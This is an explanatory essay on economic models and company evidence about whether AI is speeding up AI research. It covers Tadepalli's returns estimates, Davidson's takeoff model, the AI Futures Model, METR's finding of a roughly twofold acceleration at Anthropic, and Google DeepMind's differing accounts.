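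The simple equation assumes that AI does all of the research. In his October 2026 paper, Tadepalli drops this assumption and separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. His model uses computing power only to run AI researchers, not to train new models or test ideas.

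Neither efficiency gains nor capability gains are enough alone. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks and its labour is unlimited. People can then concentrate on the other half, but at Tadepalli's estimate of how well tasks substitute for one another, total research output rises only about sixfold. If AI can do 90% of tasks, the limit is nearly 370-fold. Efficiency gains alone therefore stall once the remaining human work becomes the bottleneck. Capability gains alone fail because the same number of AI researchers, running on the same chips, has to cover more tasks.

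Each kind of progress has its own returns, and a self-sustaining acceleration requires both to be above 1. For efficiency, the estimate is the 1.07 in the table. For capability, it is

r_C = k × s × g_h / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

Here g_h is the growth rate of METR's time horizons (1.93 a year), s is the share of that growth due to better software (0.46), and g_R is the growth rate of research staff (0.86). The substitutability of tasks, σ, is 0.61. The parameter k describes how research work is spread between short and long tasks. Its estimated value of 1.31 means that each time the horizon doubles, AI can take over 60% of the work still left to people. Together, these values give returns of 3.45.

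In simulations that varied all of these inputs, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower returns in 80% of cases. The result depended mostly on how fast efficiency is growing. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The growth of time horizons made almost no difference, so METR's steeper trend from November would barely change his answer.

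The capability estimate is probably too high. It assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer, but GPT-5 consistently failed some tasks close to its horizon. If research includes short tasks that AI keeps failing, longer horizons won't remove the need for people as quickly as the formula implies.

### Chips for experiments

AI researchers also have to test their ideas, which requires chips. If a laboratory's chips are all in use, a thousand additional researchers may spend most of their time waiting to run tests.

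Suppose that labour and experiments matter equally, so that doubling either one raises research output by a factor of √2. With a fixed number of chips for experiments, research output is then proportional to the square root of S, and the feedback equation becomes

dE/dt = cE^(r/2)

Progress now accelerates only if r is above 2. The estimate of r is also lower, because past gains came from more experiments as well as more staff. If computing power for experiments grew 4.5-fold a year, as it did for the largest training runs, the combined research input grew at a rate of about 1.18 instead of 0.86. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92, by 1.18 gives an r of 0.78, far below 2.

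This is the best argument against a software explosion, but it depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. Published estimates range from not at all to fairly easily, according to Tadepalli, whose own model leaves experiments out. AI researchers might choose better experiments, run smaller ones or turn to problems that need less computing power. More efficient software also reduces the computing power that many experiments need, so the same chips can run more of them. The square-root formula leaves out all of these possibilities, and no one has measured their effects well.

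Time could also be a bottleneck. In the feedback equation, each improvement affects research immediately, but companies need weeks or months to train and test a large model. If the equation gives a doubling time shorter than that, engineers could not achieve it with the same process.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's 2023 model tries to turn these considerations into a takeoff time. It measures progress in effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10^36 operations with the algorithms of 2020, and that AI able to do 20% of them would need a ten-thousandth as much. The takeoff is the time it takes to cross this 10,000-fold gap. The simulation repeats four steps:

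1. Spending and AI labour determine how much research goes into chips and algorithms.
2. The research makes both more efficient, with diminishing returns.
3. Better chips, better algorithms and larger budgets raise the effective compute of the largest training run.
4. The new level of effective compute determines which tasks AI can do, including research tasks, and so how much AI labour is available for the first step.

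Davidson expected effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. Crossing the gap would take 5.7 years at the lower rate and two years at the higher one. His median of 2.9 years implies average growth of about 24-fold a year. He found that AI's help with research shortened the takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, which suggests that the median would have been about seven years without it. When takeoff lasts less than a year in the model, much of the growth also comes from companies devoting a larger share of the world's chips to training.

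The size of the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do them all is mostly a judgement. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, which in a language model would correspond to roughly ten times the training computation. If the gap were tenfold, growth of 24-fold a year would close it in under nine months. But AI has large advantages in some tasks, such as those with plentiful training data, so it may master 20% of work long before it can do the rest. Farm machinery, for example, replaced most of the work people did in 1700, but far from all of it.

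Davidson also gave a 30% chance that AI would go from automating 20% of AI research to automating all of it in less than three years, compared with about 50% for the same transition in the whole economy. He expected AI to begin automating research earlier than other work, so by the time it could do 20% of the work in the economy, it would already be helping considerably with its own development.

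### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model starts from METR's time horizons and has three stages. In the first, AI becomes able to replace a company's entire coding staff. In the second, it catches up with the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In the third, it improves itself without human help. Labour and chips for experiments limit progress in all three stages.

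Research taste matters because faster coding helps little once experiments are the bottleneck, while better taste gets more out of each experiment. The final stage depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. If taste alone improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last in the median case, equivalent to an r of about 0.8 in the simple equation. Successive doublings became faster in 38% of simulations. In the group's earlier model, which it used for the scenario *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, equivalent to an r of about 2.

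Computing power also keeps growing in the new model, so progress can continue even when the feedback from taste is weak. One set of inputs gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of fully automated coding and a 43% chance within three years. The forecaster who chose those inputs raised the figures to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design and manufacturing.

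The forecasters say that many of the inputs are intuitive guesses. They based their estimate of how fast research taste improves on how quickly AI had passed through the range of human ability on other measures, which may not be a good guide. When takeoff starts is also sensitive to the assumed shape of the time-horizon trend. With another forecaster's inputs, AI would automate coding in 2029 if horizons grew faster than exponentially, in 2030 if they doubled every four months, and in 2034 if they grew exponentially at the older rate. Eleven months later, METR published a slightly shorter doubling time of 3.6 months.

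### A twofold acceleration at Anthropic

Outsiders can rarely measure this feedback because the companies hold the necessary data. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR unusual access. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week investigation in which METR's researchers studied internal models, training computation and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR's main estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. After considering all the evidence, METR judged that models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would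 not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Including the latest unreleased internal models raised the estimate from an earlier figure of about 1.7, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Including models from other companies lowered it to 1.4. Anthropic had progressed relatively slowly before, so some of its acceleration may be catching up. Its models may also have improved more at the benchmarks than at other work.

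The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that is right, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. But the investigators had no decisive evidence, Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves, and other factors probably contributed to the gains of late 2025. AI had not yet carried out any major, high-impact training task on its own.

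Progress has also sped up before for reasons unrelated to this feedback. Epoch AI linked the acceleration it found in April to reasoning models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic credited people for the large improvement in its Claude Mythos Preview model. The company described the gains it could identify as "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance".

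Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking the attribution to AI, and they also cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models.

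The redactions matter less for the size of the acceleration, because Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

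### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that if AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have sped up human work by much more than that. Capability depends on training computation as well as software, so if only software progress speeds up, it must become roughly two to three times as fast. If software progress depends equally on labour and experiments, labour must then become four to nine times as productive, the square of the software speed-up. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost from AI must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates the present boost at tenfold.

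In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave figures of up to twelvefold for October. The match with Cotra's estimate is weaker support than it looks, since she derived her number by assuming that AI caused the doubling. The polls are also poor evidence. METR (2026) had recommended in May that Anthropic survey more people, change how it framed the questions and offer more detailed answers. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that when staff reported a fourfold boost from Mythos, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, put the true figure nearer 1.6. By Cotra's reasoning, a 1.6-fold boost to labour would speed up software progress by about 26% and overall progress by about 15%.

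Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But we can't tell from one doubling of the pace whether the acceleration will compound. When AI starts adding to human labour, research input jumps and progress speeds up whatever r is. If r is below 1, the pace will then begin to fall unless chips or staff grow fast enough to compensate. If r is 1.07, each doubling of efficiency will raise the pace by less than 5%, which would be impossible to detect with an error range as wide as METR's. A forecaster would need to follow the pace through several more doublings.

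### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's own AI progress, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The Argon model scored above the trend, but Google attributed the higher score to more computing power and organisational investment.

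Yet AI was writing most of the company's code. The share of code changes that were at least about three-quarters AI-written rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). People still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of changes. A large rise in AI-written code without faster progress suggests that writing code was not holding research back. Alternatively, ideas may have become harder to find, and AI only kept progress from slowing.

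In an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in its growing capabilities. The company had released four Gemini 4 models in just over five weeks. His account is compatible with the October finding if AI's contribution became important only in the autumn, or if he was comparing progress with what it would have been without AI. But he gave no measurement of the effect, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. The October finding is better evidence about the rate of progress up to that point, although it comes from an index that outsiders can't inspect.

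Differences between companies might be real, since Anthropic could have better tools or research that is easier to automate. To find out, outsiders would need comparable data from each company. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies track the number of researchers, how they spend their time, how much computing power goes to each activity, and how people perform on research tasks with and without AI. Staff numbers and the computing power used for experiments would be particularly useful for estimating r, because together they measure the research input that forecasters now infer from headcount alone.
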